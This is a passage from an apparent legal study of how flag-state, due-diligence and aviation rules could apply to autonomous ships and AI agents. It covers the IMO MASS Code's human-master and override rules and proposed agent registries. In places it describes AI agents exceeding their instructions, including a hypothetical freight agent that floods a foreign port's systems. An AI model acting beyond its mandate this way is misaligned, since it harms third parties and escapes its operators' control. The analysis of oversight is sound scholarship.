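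The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) first had to decide what happens if a ship has hardly any connection with its flag state. Guinean patrol boats arrested the tanker *Saiga* in 1997 after it refuelled fishing vessels off Guinea. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but according to the case note *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001), it had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager and a Swiss charterer. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so could not carry out a flag state's duties. Treves, a judge of the tribunal, wrote that all but two of the cases the tribunal had decided by then involved ships that had changed flags or had only modest connections with the flag they flew.

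In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999) the tribunal rejected Guinea's argument. Heidar (2026), in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, traces the tribunal's reasoning to the drafting history. In 1956 the International Law Commission proposed the genuine link as a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality, but governments dropped it from the 1958 treaty on the high seas. The tribunal concluded that the link exists to make flag states perform their duties more effectively, not to let other states challenge a registration.

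ITLOS confirmed this in its *Judgment in the M/V "Virginia G" Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau)* (2014). Guinea-Bissau had arrested the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker, in August 2009 for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing. Guinea-Bissau also argued that the ship had no genuine link to Panama. The tribunal answered that a genuine link is not a precondition for registering a ship. Once the ship is registered, the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it so that it follows generally accepted international rules.

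What it owes became clearer in an advisory opinion that a group of West African states requested on illegal fishing. Scholars had long treated Article 94 as a provision about seaworthiness and crews, according to Heidar. ITLOS (2015) held that its list of measures is only indicative, and that flag states must also make sure their vessels do not fish illegally in the zones of the states that had asked. The duty is one of conduct, so a flag state must "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" but does not have to prevent every violation. It has to:

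- prohibit its vessels from fishing in those zones without the coastal state's permission;
- have mechanisms to monitor compliance and enforce the rules;
- set penalties high enough to deter violations and take away the profits;
- investigate reports from the coastal state, act on them if appropriate, and tell that state what it did.

A vessel's illegal catch is not in itself attributable to the flag state, which is liable only for its own lack of diligence. If the state took all necessary and appropriate measures, it is not liable. ITLOS added that the number of violations does not decide whether the state is liable. Even a single illegal trip can expose a breach if the state had no enforcement system. Repeated trips do not prove a breach if the system was sound, though in practice a long run of violations would be good evidence that it did not work.

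The opinion is not binding, and it concerns fishing in a limited area. Heidar reports that Judge Paik, in a separate opinion, considered that the flag state's duty to ensure compliance with coastal fishing laws is also customary law, which would bind states outside the Convention. On either view, officials do not have to watch each ship. Of the four degrees of human involvement, the flag state's role is closest to authorising in advance and supervising, but it supervises the ship's operator and may never deal with the machinery directly.

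Article 94 can become more demanding without an amendment, because paragraph 5 requires flag states to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Da Luz points out that the new MASS Code for autonomous ships can't simply be equated with these standards, because it is not mandatory. In its 2024 climate opinion, the tribunal read similar words in the Convention's pollution rules as covering instruments that enough states accept. If states make the MASS Code mandatory and enough of them accept it, its rules on human oversight could become part of what Article 94 requires.

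### Flags of convenience

If owners can choose their supervisor, some will choose a lenient one. A "flag of convenience" is a registry that is open to foreign owners and has lighter requirements than others. At the start of 2026, Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets by ownership, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. UNCTAD reported in June that these three registers, together with Singapore and Hong Kong, accounted for 58% of the world's carrying capacity. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* lists 789 ships under the Greek flag and about 5,400 under Liberia's.

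Estimates of open registries' share of world tonnage depend on which registries count as open. According to ISL, the ten largest hold 55%, including 18.1% in Liberia. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, puts the share of all open registries above 70%.

A state can supervise a large foreign-owned fleet well. In January 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rated flag states on 19 criteria, including the results of port inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark. The association represents the industry that uses these registers, but port inspections are a reasonably hard test. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that a small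 state can manage a large fleet by keeping offices in a few shipping centres, relying on reputable private classification societies to inspect ships, and striking substandard ships off the register.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers flag states that are unwilling to control their ships a worse problem than those that are unable to. Since late 2022, when a price cap on Russian crude oil came into effect, a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers has carried sanctioned cargo. The insurer Allianz estimates it at about 600 ships, roughly 17% of the world's tankers. Some fly false flags, which makes them stateless and lets any state enforce its laws against them. Others are validly registered in states that knowingly shelter them, which the shipping journal *Lloyd's List* calls "flags of deceit". Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may refuse to recognise such a flag, which would leave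 the registration valid but prevent the flag state from asserting exclusive jurisdiction against them.

This proposal is not established law, and it is in tension with *Saiga*. Heidar, the tribunal's president, leaves some room for it. He notes that the attempts to disregard a flag that the tribunal has rejected were all based on weak ties between ship and state, and that it has never had to decide what follows when a flag state cannot or will not exercise control. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the International Maritime Organization is drafting non-mandatory guidelines on ship registration, partly to address fraud.

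The incentive to look for a lenient supervisor would be stronger with software. A tanker must eventually call at a port, where inspectors can board it, whereas a company can move an agent to servers in another country within minutes without sending anything physical across a border.

### Due diligence: knowledge, care and capacity

Even without a register, a state has duties over what happens on its territory. In *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice described a duty not to "knowingly" allow territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew of the mines or shift the burden of proof. But a victim can rarely gather evidence inside another state, so the Court let Britain rely on inferences. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on the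 coast would have noticed anyone laying mines there.

A state that hosts AI agents cannot watch them in this way. From outside the data centre, an agent flooding a foreign port with requests looks like any other process on a rented server. It would therefore be hard to infer that B knew what the agent was doing, as the Court inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying, at least until somebody told B.

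Under *Pulp Mills* (2010), a state's duty starts earlier, before it knows of any particular harm, because it must find out what might go wrong. Argentina complained about Uruguay's approval of pulp mills on the river between them. The Court held that due diligence requires suitable rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. If an industrial project might cause significant harm across a border, the state must also have its environmental impact assessed beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission in time, but did not find that it had broken its duties to prevent pollution.

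In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed, the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber described the standard of care, due diligence, as "a variable concept". Measures that were once good enough may fall short as scientific or technological knowledge improves, and riskier activities call for stricter care. The Chamber explained that the law uses this standard because it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

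The Chamber accepted that some duties depend on what a state is technically able to do, but it refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries. It reasoned that companies would then set up in the least demanding ones, which would become sponsoring states "of convenience". The same reasoning applies to data centres. If countries with few technical staff owed less diligence for the agents they host, operators who wanted to avoid supervision could run their agents there.

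In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice called the standard of diligence "stringent" because the threat from climate change is so serious. The standard varies with a state's capabilities, among other factors, but limited means do not excuse a state from the duty altogether. A state can be in breach if it fails to regulate emissions by private companies. The Court also accepted that the standards for judging diligence may come from non-binding texts as well as treaties, which gives voluntary codes an indirect legal effect.

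### Diligence for AI agents

When ITLOS considered what flag states had to do about illegal fishing, it could turn to the Convention for guidance on the measures. A court applying these cases to agents would have no comparable treaty to consult on whether a state should license operators, require logs or insist on an off switch. Even the proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy, not private ones. A court would have to work from general principles, national laws and voluntary codes, and its answer would be hard to predict.

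It is easier to argue about what a state should know. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable to anyone who deploys one, even if the exact behaviour is not. In November 2026 the State of California sued the OpenAI Foundation over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, and accused it of developing and testing them without adequate safeguards. The paper's argument concerns companies under domestic law, and California's allegations are unproven, but similar reasoning could apply to governments. A regulator in C, where the freight agent's model comes from, could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

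General awareness of this kind supports a duty to regulate, but a state must know about a particular operation before it has a duty to stop it. Suppose that two hours into the outage, technicians in D trace the requests to a data centre in B and telephone B's cybersecurity agency. If the agency can have the server suspended within minutes but leaves the message until the morning, B has a case to answer for the last seven hours. It probably has none for the first two, unless it was legally required to monitor for such operations.

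A's position depends on what it had done before that night. If A has rules for companies that deploy agents, inspects some of them and fines those that ignore the rules, the port's loss does not by itself put A in breach. This follows from the 2015 opinion, under which a diligent flag state is not liable for an illegal catch. If A has no rules, it is much more exposed to a claim, though D would still have to show that international law required some. Even a willing government will find monitoring difficult, because it can't easily inspect agents that a company does not know it has. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, agents are already at work inside most organisations without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

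### Whether harm through software counts

The duty to prevent harm across borders developed from disputes over smoke, rivers and mines. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on prevention, which are separate from its Articles on State Responsibility, cover activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". States should require prior authorisation for such activities based on a risk assessment, notify the states likely to be harmed, and take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise its risk. If these rules applied to AI agents, they would amount to a licensing system.

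On a broad reading, the articles cover the freight agent, because refrigerated containers lost power and vaccines spoiled. The Commission's commentary suggests a narrower reading, under which the activity itself must have a physical quality and its consequences must result from that quality. In the commentary's example, the articles cover stockpiling weapons because explosives can blow up by accident, not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. Sending booking requests has no comparable physical quality, so on the narrow reading the spoiled vaccines would fall outside the articles, as would a purely financial loss.

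The Commission set this limit to keep the subject manageable, not to exempt computers. It wanted to exclude harm from economic policies, such as one country's interest rates hurting another's exporters. An agent that takes down a port's system is much more like a factory leak than like monetary policy, because a particular operation does traceable damage to a particular victim. This is a good argument for extending the rule to software, but it is not evidence that states have done so.

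The non-binding Tallinn Manual 2.0 sets out its experts' view that a state must exercise due diligence so that its territory and the cyber infrastructure under its control are not used for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Serious interference with critical infrastructure can meet this threshold even without physical damage. Once a state knows of such an operation, or should know, it must take all feasible measures to end it. But the experts did not accept a general duty to monitor networks or to prevent operations that nobody has yet planned. The Manual would therefore cover B's unanswered telephone call if the outage was serious enough and affected one of D's rights, but it would not require B to screen the agents on its servers.

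Governments disagree on whether such a duty exists. The Netherlands stated in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in cyberspace and that the adverse consequences need not include physical damage. Others, including France, Germany and Japan, also treat it as binding. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet satisfied that a cyber-specific obligation had emerged, and Israel and the United Kingdom have expressed similar doubts. Sceptics point to a voluntary norm that UN members endorsed in 2015, under which states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for wrongful acts by means of information technology. They ask why governments would have made the norm voluntary if a binding rule already existed. Supporters reply that the general duty from *Corfu Channel* applies to any use of territory and needs no special version for computers. This seems right in principle, since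 the judgment did not depend on the weapon being a mine, but it does not settle how serious the harm must be or how much a state has to do.

Automation raises a similar doubt at sea. UNCLOS defines marine pollution in terms of human acts, and Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, suggests that a spill caused directly by an autonomous ship's technology might not count as pollution, though she notes that a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels would still apply. But the definition covers what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and someone who sends out a ship that later leaks oil has surely introduced the oil indirectly. A court that excused the flag state because no human directly caused the spill would defeat the purpose of the rule.

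### Identifiers and registers for agents

Several writers have proposed giving AI agents something like an aircraft's registration marks. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to question after an incident, and a victim could use it to find out whom to call to have a malfunctioning agent shut down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most worthwhile for agents that can have large effects, such as those that make payments.

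*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes an independent legal registry that would list each AI system as a legal object and tie it to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms attached to the entry would set what the agent may do, software would check each act against them, and revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". The registry is meant to close what the paper calls the "legal attribution gap", since current protocols can show only that an agent exists and has technical permission to use a system.

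With even a simple identifier, staff at the port in D could have read the agent's number from the incoming requests, looked up the freight company and called an emergency contact within minutes. They would also have known from the registration which government to approach. Under present law, they would have to work that out from the location of the company, the servers and the developer.

A register needs a unit to record, however, and agents are harder to count than ships. An agent can start copies of itself, hand work to other agents or switch to a different model halfway through a task. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem involved dozens of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* defines an agent broadly enough to include copies, agents created by other agents and groups acting together, but a register of all of these would be out of date within the hour. It may be more practical to register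 the operator and each deployment, and to require every agent in a deployment to carry that deployment's registration number.

A register would also have to stay current. Shipping has a partial precedent in the Continuous Synopsis Record, which is mandatory. Heidar explains that it tracks changes in a ship's flag, ownership, classification society and management. An agent's record could list changes of operator, model and host.

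The people most likely to misuse an agent are the least likely to register it. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on a private computer, and the paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits. It proposes making registration a condition of economic participation, with organisations admitting only registered agents to their systems. Ports similarly turn away ships without valid papers. This would work best for agents used for trade, like the freight company's, and less well against agents built to attack, which would try to get in without permission. Refusing all unregistered agents would also shut out harmless ones, such as a student's experiment. A central list of who uses agents, and for what, would be valuable to spies and intrusive governments.

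The law of the sea suggests that registering an agent would not make a state responsible for whatever the agent does, since a vessel's violations are not in themselves attributable to its flag state. The registering state would take on a duty to supervise the operator, and other states would know where to send their complaints. But a registry that collected fees without supervising operators would repeat the problem of flags of convenience. States could reduce that risk by following space law and limiting registration to states with a real part in the activity, such as the one where the operator is based or the one that hosts the servers.

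## The human master of an autonomous ship

A flag state exercises much of its control over a ship through the master, the person who commands it. Software can now steer a cargo ship with nobody on board. How far the binding rules on masters, watchkeeping and rescue allow this depends on whether each rule requires a person on board or only requires somebody to do a job. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has kept the human master in its MASS Code but allows the master to work ashore.

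### Binding rules that assume a crew

Article 94(4) of UNCLOS requires the flag state to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of" a master and officers with appropriate qualifications, but it does not specify where they must be. The same paragraph requires charts and navigational equipment to be "on board", which suggests that being in charge is different from being on board, although nobody in 1982 was planning for remote masters. Da Luz similarly finds nothing in the Convention that makes the bridge the legal source of command. The crew's qualifications and numbers must suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. A state can therefore argue that a highly automated ship needs very few people on board, or none, but the ship must still have a master.

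Article 98 requires the flag state to make its masters help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost, and go as fast as possible to people they learn are in distress. Heidar notes that the Convention places this duty on the flag state, not directly on the master. Masters need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and they must go to a rescue only so far as "may reasonably be expected". SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and the 1979 search and rescue convention contain similar duties, according to *Legal Framework* (2025), from the Cranston Inquiry, a British inquiry into deaths in the English Channel. The wording of Article 98 does not require the master to be on board, but getting someone out of the water normally takes a crew.

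Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight and hearing, as well as by all other available means. This too is a function, and a person ashore who watches live camera images and listens through microphones on the ship could plausibly perform it. It is less clear whether software alone could, because "sight and hearing" normally refer to human senses and the rule mentions them separately from other means, such as radar.

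SOLAS requires ships to have enough competent crew but lets the flag state set the minimum for each ship in a safe manning document. The treaty therefore does not clearly rule out a minimum of zero.

The 1978 convention on training and watchkeeping (STCW) contains the clearest requirement for a human to be present. It applies to seafarers serving on board and requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. A ship with an empty bridge therefore does not comply unless a remote office can count as such a location.

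Even the rules that require only a function were written when someone was always on board to perform it. The preamble to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation developed its existing instruments assuming every ship would have a minimum crew on board.

### What the Code covers

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It covers cargo ships, and the remote operations centres that control them, if the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient for their autonomous or remote functions. It excludes warships. The Code is voluntary, but a flag state that certifies ships under it makes its provisions conditions of the certificate. A ship that changes flag loses its certificate, and the new flag state should issue another only once it is fully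 satisfied that the ship complies, which makes it a little harder for an owner to escape a strict regulator.

The Code applies to individual functions. If software handles collision avoidance on a fully crewed ship, that function falls under the Code even though people do everything else. The technology has to replace or supplement the crew in a function they would otherwise perform, so more automation does not by itself bring a ship under the Code.

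The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". Control actions include gathering and analysing information, and making and carrying out decisions. This definition is wider than the usual meaning of "AI agent", since a fixed program that only keeps an engine at the right temperature would qualify. It also allows software to supervise other software. Before approval, the company must describe which functions are autonomous, which human or software agent performs each one, who or what supervises it, and where all of them are.

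### The master and the remote operators

However much the software does, an autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time and information to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The master should be on the ship if anyone else is on board, but may otherwise be at a remote operations centre.

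The chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may command, so each administration decides the ratio of ships to people. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and all the flag states concerned must approve its plan for watches and other duties. If a company wants to give a second ship to a centre whose operators have approval for only one, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

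Others besides the master also have duties. Under paragraph 8.7.1, everyone responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should always be "able and prepared" to take over the autonomous functions without putting the task at risk (paragraph 8.7.2), and they are entitled to "ample time and sufficient information" to do so (paragraph 8.7.4).

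The software, in turn, must give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, show them the status of each task, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. The Code does not define "ample" in minutes, and no single figure would work both in mid-ocean and in a crowded strait. Only evidence about human performance can show whether people can take over at short notice.

An operator should be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control the ship's navigation. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of that system, since otherwise a fault in the navigation software could also disable the override. These details are in Part III of the Code, whose chapters a flag state can agree to waive, depending on how the ship works. The provisions on the human master and the general power to intervene are in Part II, which applies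 in all cases.

The master also has to approve the voyage plan, and any later change to it, before the navigation system can use it. The software may steer and avoid collisions within that plan, but it has to alert the master if conditions require a deviation. The Code thus combines two of the four degrees of human involvement: approval for the plan, and monitoring with a power to override for the voyage. It would not permit the arrangement in the freight company's case, where an employee set a goal in the evening and read the agent's log the next morning.

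Friedman, working from the draft Code, saw a contradiction between calling a ship autonomous and requiring people to oversee it. She also doubted whether a function could be fully autonomous if minimum-manning rules still put people on board. The adopted Code lets remote operators fill the posts in the manning document, so a ship can sail with no one on board. The broader contradiction seems less serious than it sounds. The Code calls a process autonomous if it is designed to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a process can meet that definition while a person stands by to stop it. But owners who have to keep qualified people constantly ready to take over every function will save less on crew than they might expect from the word "autonomous".

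### When the ship leaves its limits

Each ship needs an "operational envelope", a description of what it can safely do and under what conditions, including sea area, weather, traffic and communications coverage. If one system fails but the ship as a whole can stay within its envelope, it is in a degraded state and may continue. If it can't, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have fixed in advance. Stopping and holding position, for instance, is sensible in open water but dangerous in a shipping lane, so a ship may need several fallback states. The company has to assess the risks of each one, and the response has to be testable. If the ship can't reach or keep to a fallback state, contingency plans apply.

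After an incident, investigators need to know what the software did and whether anyone could have stopped it. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations completely, including remote commands and automated decisions. Companies should keep these logs for a set period of at least 30 days, and the flag state and marine investigators can request them. Thirty days is rather short, because another ship's complaint about a near miss could easily take longer to reach the right office.

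### A lost link near a vessel in distress

Suppose a cargo ship is crossing the open sea at night with nobody on board. Software steers it, and the master and a remote operator are on watch in a centre 600 kilometres away. At 02:10 the ship loses its satellite link. Ten minutes later, a fishing boat with four people on board, six nautical miles from the ship, radios a distress call.

The Code's requirements apply well before that night. Surveyors should have tested the ship, the centre and the connection between them. Communications should keep their full capacity after any single failure, so one broken antenna should not cut the ship off. The ship and the centre should also have a rescue plan specific to this ship. In this example, all of these requirements were met, but the main and backup links both failed.

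The ship may now carry on only if its envelope allows it. If the company has shown that the ship can sail safely for half an hour without a link, it is only in a degraded state. Otherwise, it should enter a fallback state and notify the remote operators, although it cannot send that notice over the lost link. The Code itself sets no time limit, but if communications fail after a security incident, the ship should go into fallback and stay there until it has a secure connection again. Its machinery has to keep working without a link, and it still has to avoid other ships.

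The centre therefore has to detect the problem with its own equipment, which should show the state of the connection and raise an alert when communications fail. Its staff can try to restore the link or transfer control of the ship to another approved centre that can still reach it. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and a master at the second centre would need a few minutes to understand the situation before accepting command.

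At 02:25 the coastguard telephones the master about the fishing boat. The master is still responsible for the ship but cannot steer it. The master can only report the ship's last known position, tell the coastguard that it is out of contact, and help find another vessel. SOLAS requires masters who cannot go to a rescue to record the reason in the log.

The ship may have received the distress call itself, but its software cannot turn the ship towards the boat on its own, because the Code requires the master to approve any change to the voyage plan. The chapter on search and rescue addresses the master's duties and does not cover a ship that the master cannot reach. The designers could have included rescue in a fallback state, so that the ship would approach the caller, stop at a safe distance, switch on its deck lights and relay the call. The Code seems to allow this, since the master could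 approve it in advance, but does not require it.

Under Article 98, the master has a good defence, because nobody can reasonably expect a person to steer a ship without a link to it. Halog, in *(No) Help in Sight*, looks instead at preparation before the voyage. He argues that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare for rescue, because the rule would otherwise be useless. This is his answer to scholars who would lower the standard of rescue for uncrewed ships because nobody is on board to carry it out. An uncrewed ship could have equipment for people to climb aboard, and could provide shelter, food, water and basic medical supplies, but not trained care. In his view, the obstacle is mainly cost, and a flag state that allows a ship to sail without such preparations has not shown due diligence.

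This is persuasive, because otherwise an owner could avoid the duty by building a ship that could not help. In the example, a court would have to ask why both links failed together and whether the rescue plan accounted for a loss of contact.

IMO has moved closer to Halog's position. After the committee's June 2025 session, Marine Link reported a decision that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress. In the draft that Halog discussed, rescue equipment that works without a crew and accommodation for survivors were "expected performances", the Code's most detailed level. The adopted text makes both functional requirements, one level up, but still leaves each flag state to decide exactly what equipment a ship needs.

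At 02:50 the link comes back. The master checks the ship's condition and surroundings, takes over and sends it to the fishing boat. The four people climb aboard the ship, which has to shelter them safely and let them talk to the centre. Under the Code, the master should also be on board if there are "crew or persons on board", which read literally now includes the survivors. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that a rescue makes it improper for the master to be ashore, since they expected survivors to communicate with a remote centre. The rule is best read as not covering survivors, but a binding version should exclude them expressly.

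### A gap in capability

For forty minutes the master was responsible for a ship they could not control. Da Luz calls this a capability gap and considers it a more precise description of the danger than the "responsibility gap" that many writers fear, in which no human answers for what a machine does. The Code always names a responsible human, but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the job requires.

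The master needs accurate information in a form that he or she can judge. Da Luz thinks the master must be able to tell whether the output is reliable in the present conditions, but does not need an explanation of every step in the computation. Warnings have to come early enough for an override to work. The division of authority between the master, the operators, the company and the centre has to be clear, particularly if one centre runs several ships and alarms from two of them go off together. The records have to show afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible.

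By the same argument, a flag state meets Articles 94 and 98 only on paper if it approves a ship whose master cannot in practice command it or send it to a rescue.

Responsibility can still be unclear when a master has no means of acting. A court would be inclined to excuse the master, and victims would have to seek compensation from the company, the software's developer or the flag state. The Code makes this easier by requiring software to be traceable to those who develop, deploy or operate it, but it does not specify which of them should pay. Giving masters the means to do their job is the right priority, but rules are still needed on who is responsible when those means fail.

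### What the committee left open

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) shows that governments postponed questions in order to finish the Code, including whether a master may delegate tasks and duties. A working group had discussed delegation, and the committee agreed that separate provisions were not needed "at this stage". The Code therefore does not settle whether a master who is asleep, or busy with another ship, can let a remote operator approve a changed voyage plan. Letting the navigation software approve it would be odd, because the software would then be approving its own plan.

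The committee left each flag state to decide whether a remote centre counts as part of the bridge. The Code allows a state to treat a centre as a location "directly associated" with the bridge, the phrase that STCW uses for places such as the chartroom. One delegation objected that there was too little experience of remote centres to decide this, and that the new text should not change mandatory rules on bridge watches, but the working group kept the wording. A voluntary code cannot amend a treaty, and extending "directly associated" from a room beside the bridge to a building in another country is a bold interpretation. Other parties to STCW may disagree with a state that relies on it.

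Training standards will come in three steps. The first is the Code's general provisions, which require remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, plus training in remote operations. Guidance is to follow while states gain experience with the Code, and mandatory standards are to come after that. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to include provisions on how humans and automation interact, which is surprising because the Code relies heavily on people taking over from machines.

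One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so it would help victims most in cases like the lost link, where the person in command could do nothing.

The Cook Islands complained that the draft took too little account of the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, especially those from developing countries. The Code has rules on training, rest and fatigue for people who work on these ships or control them, but none for people whose jobs disappear. Other delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical experts and institutions to oversee such ships. This is also a safety problem, because the Code leaves many decisions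 to the flag state.

UNCLOS gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, but passage is not innocent if a ship gathers information to the prejudice of the coastal state's security. Friedman points out that an autonomous ship's systems might collect such information unintentionally, and that the Code deals more with risks to those systems than with risks they create for others. The resolution adopting the Code urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships, but only if they are satisfied that a ship complies with the Code and with any additional safety measures needed in their jurisdiction.

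### The road to a binding code

The committee adopted the voluntary Code in May 2026, as scheduled. Marine Link's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code* had reported that target date from the road map the committee revised in December 2024. The IMO plans to start developing the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, probably through a new chapter of SOLAS (IMO, 2026).

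Several delegations told the committee's working group that these dates were unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to reconsider. The doubts seem justified, as the first step is already late. The mandatory version is supposed to draw on an "experience-building phase" in which states report how the voluntary Code works in practice, but the group ran out of time in May before discussing how to organise one.

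That task passed to the committee's next session. *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), an IMO circular to member states, schedules the session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December the committee had not yet met or decided anything. Under the draft instructions from May, a working group would design the phase, write a standard reporting form, specify a database for the results and tell IMO's technical sub-committees which parts of the Code to review.

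There is still little experience to draw on. IMO describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, and the current stage of Japan's national trials involves four vessels and two remote centres. With so few ships, what states choose to record matters a great deal. Da Luz wants the phase to cover transfers of command between centres, weak connections, simultaneous alarms from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override a system under time pressure. States may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from routine voyages. If a passing trawler had picked up the four fishermen before the link came back, the cargo ship's voyage would have counted as a success in a simple tally of casualties.

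## The remote pilot and the limits on autonomous flight

Aviation has had a treaty rule on pilotless aircraft since 1944, whereas shipping has only a voluntary code for vessels with nobody on board. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, a pilotless aircraft may fly over a state's territory only with that state's special authorisation and on its terms. Each party must also ensure that such flights, in regions open to civil aircraft, are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". The Convention does not specify whether a person must control the aircraft. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, has so far written detailed operating rules mainly for aircraft flown by a remote pilot over a radio link.

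### Which aircraft are pilotless

ICAO takes "without a pilot" in Article 8 to mean without a pilot on board. In 2004 its Assembly endorsed a description that covers both aircraft controlled from another place and those that are "programmed and fully autonomous". *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (Fiallos Pazmino, 2019) sets out a narrower reading, under which Article 8 would apply only to aircraft that fly themselves, because in ordinary English an aircraft that somebody flies from the ground has a pilot.

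ICAO's *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015) explains that the drafters meant the rule to include aircraft guided by radio. States had already added a similar rule to the 1919 Paris Convention in 1929. CANSO, the industry body for air navigation services, says in *Still going strong* (2019) that the drafters were probably thinking of missiles.

Because ICAO's reading has prevailed, Article 8 covers an aircraft that nobody can influence in flight. It does not ban such an aircraft outright, but each state on the route can refuse it or attach conditions.

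The authorisation is separate from the traffic rights that airlines use, and ICAO compares it to the permission a military aircraft needs. Annex 2 to the Convention, the rules of the air, sets out the procedure for remotely piloted aircraft. The operator needs approval from the state of take-off and every state overflown, and must coordinate with air traffic services before crossing the high seas. Requests are due at least seven days before the flight unless a state decides otherwise. In a 2016 ICAO survey, 26 of the 61 states that replied had received such a request in the previous two years. They had approved about 80% of them, according to Fiallos Pazmino.

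### Does "controlled" require a person?

One argument for requiring a person is that the drafters wrote "controlled" when they could simply have prohibited dangerous flights. In the summer of 1944, Germany had fired thousands of V-1 flying bombs at London. These followed a preset course that nobody could correct after launch. The diplomats who met in Chicago that November may well have wanted somebody in control of any pilotless aircraft near an airliner.

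Later ICAO documents also give a person the central role. The glossary entry *autonomous aircraft*, by Brazil's aviation authority ANAC, quotes a 2011 ICAO circular that calls the remote pilot's functions "essential to the safe and predictable operation of the aircraft". Fiallos Pazmino agrees that a remote pilot is still essential near civil aircraft, partly because the technology for doing without one was under development in 2019. That reason would weaken as the technology improved.

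Article 8 can also be read as allowing control without a person, because it does not name who must do the controlling. It requires only that the flight be controlled so that it does not endanger civil aircraft. ICAO also says that the article applies to fully autonomous aircraft. If only a person could control a flight, these aircraft could not enter airspace open to civil traffic, even with the consent of every state on the route. A supporter of the reading that requires a human could accept this result, because autonomous aircraft could still fly in airspace closed to civil traffic.

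Balloons are harder to reconcile with the human reading. ICAO classes unmanned free balloons as unmanned aircraft, so in its view Article 8 covers them. Nobody steers a weather balloon, yet under conditions in Annex 2, states let balloons drift through airspace that airliners use. A heavy balloon must carry at least two independent devices for ending the flight, which may be automatic. How parties apply a treaty is evidence of what it means, and states have long accepted that a balloon can be controlled through its design and conditions fixed before launch.

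The second reading therefore seems better. Under it, a state must still be able to show in advance what will keep the aircraft away from others, whether that is a pilot, a tested program or a closed corridor, because a run of safe flights could be luck. This is fairly easy for a balloon, whose worst behaviour is well understood, but would be much harder for an AI system that chooses for itself how to reach a destination.

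### The pilot-in-command moves to the ground

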